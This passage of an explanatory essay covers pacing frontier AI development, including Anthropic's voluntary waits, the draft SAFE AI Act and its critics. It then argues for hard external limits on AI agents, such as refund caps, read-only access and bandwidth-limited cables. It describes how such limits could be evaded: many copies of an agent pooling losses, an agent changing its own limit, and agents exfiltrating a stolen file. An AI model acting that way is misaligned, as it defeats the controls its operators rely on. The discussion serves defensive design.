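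Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models follow once AI can improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The waits could add less, because the company could keep using its older models for research during them. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this a lot in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh.

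In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards a legal limit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure than capabilities, and an inspector can count chips without trusting the model or its developer. But as training methods improve, the same inputs produce more capable systems, so the government would have to keep tightening a bound on inputs.

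The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

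David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. As Parekh describes it, the framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection. But it also leaves smaller models without a limit, and safety advocates worry about those too, especially models that anyone can download and modify.

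There are also doubts about letting AI companies write the rules, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than one already before Congress and arguably made it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Germany's accident insurers wrote the first contact limits for robots and funded the experiments behind the later ones. Because they pay when a worker gets hurt, they had a direct financial reason not to set the limits too high, which gave robotics an advantage. The SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. That could give developers, and any insurers they have, a similar reason for caution.

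### Where the analogy holds best

The robot analogy works much better for particular actions than for capability as a whole. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop can measure the harm in dollars and decide how much it could afford to lose. The payment system can enforce a daily limit without any information about the agent, and most legitimate refunds fit under that limit. All four conditions therefore hold, at least for losses from refunds.

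The table gives some limits of this kind. They resemble a robot arm's energy tank, which blocks further movement when its energy budget runs out.

| Limit | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $500 a day in refunds | Money lost through refunds | False promises to customers |
| Read-only access to a database | Changes and deletions | Copying private records |
| 100 emails an hour | The scale of a spam campaign | One very damaging email |
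| A fixed amount of computing time | Long unsupervised runs | Harm that takes only minutes |
| No internet connection | Direct attacks on other computers | Flawed code that people later use |

The last column is the digital equivalent of a force-limited robot holding a knife. A limit on one kind of action doesn't cover the others, so someone has to work out what else the agent could do with its access. They have to repeat this when the agent gets a new tool, just as an installer has to retest a robot after fitting a new gripper.

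If the $500 limit applies to each copy of the agent, 20 copies can lose $10,000 a day, so the limit has to apply to the account that pays. The agent must not have the password for changing the limit. Even one action a day may be too many if nobody can undo it, such as publishing customer data, so the shop should require a person's approval for these actions or block them completely.

Limits like these let a company use a very capable model for a modest job, as long as the model can't break through them. The safest ones depend on hardware. In the stolen file example, the limit of 1 gigabyte a day failed because it applied to each agent separately. If the only cable out of the building carries at most 1 gigabyte a day, the theft takes 1,000 days no matter how many agents take part, unless they can compress the file or find another way out. That limit still leaves room for a lot of useful work,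 since a gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of plain text.
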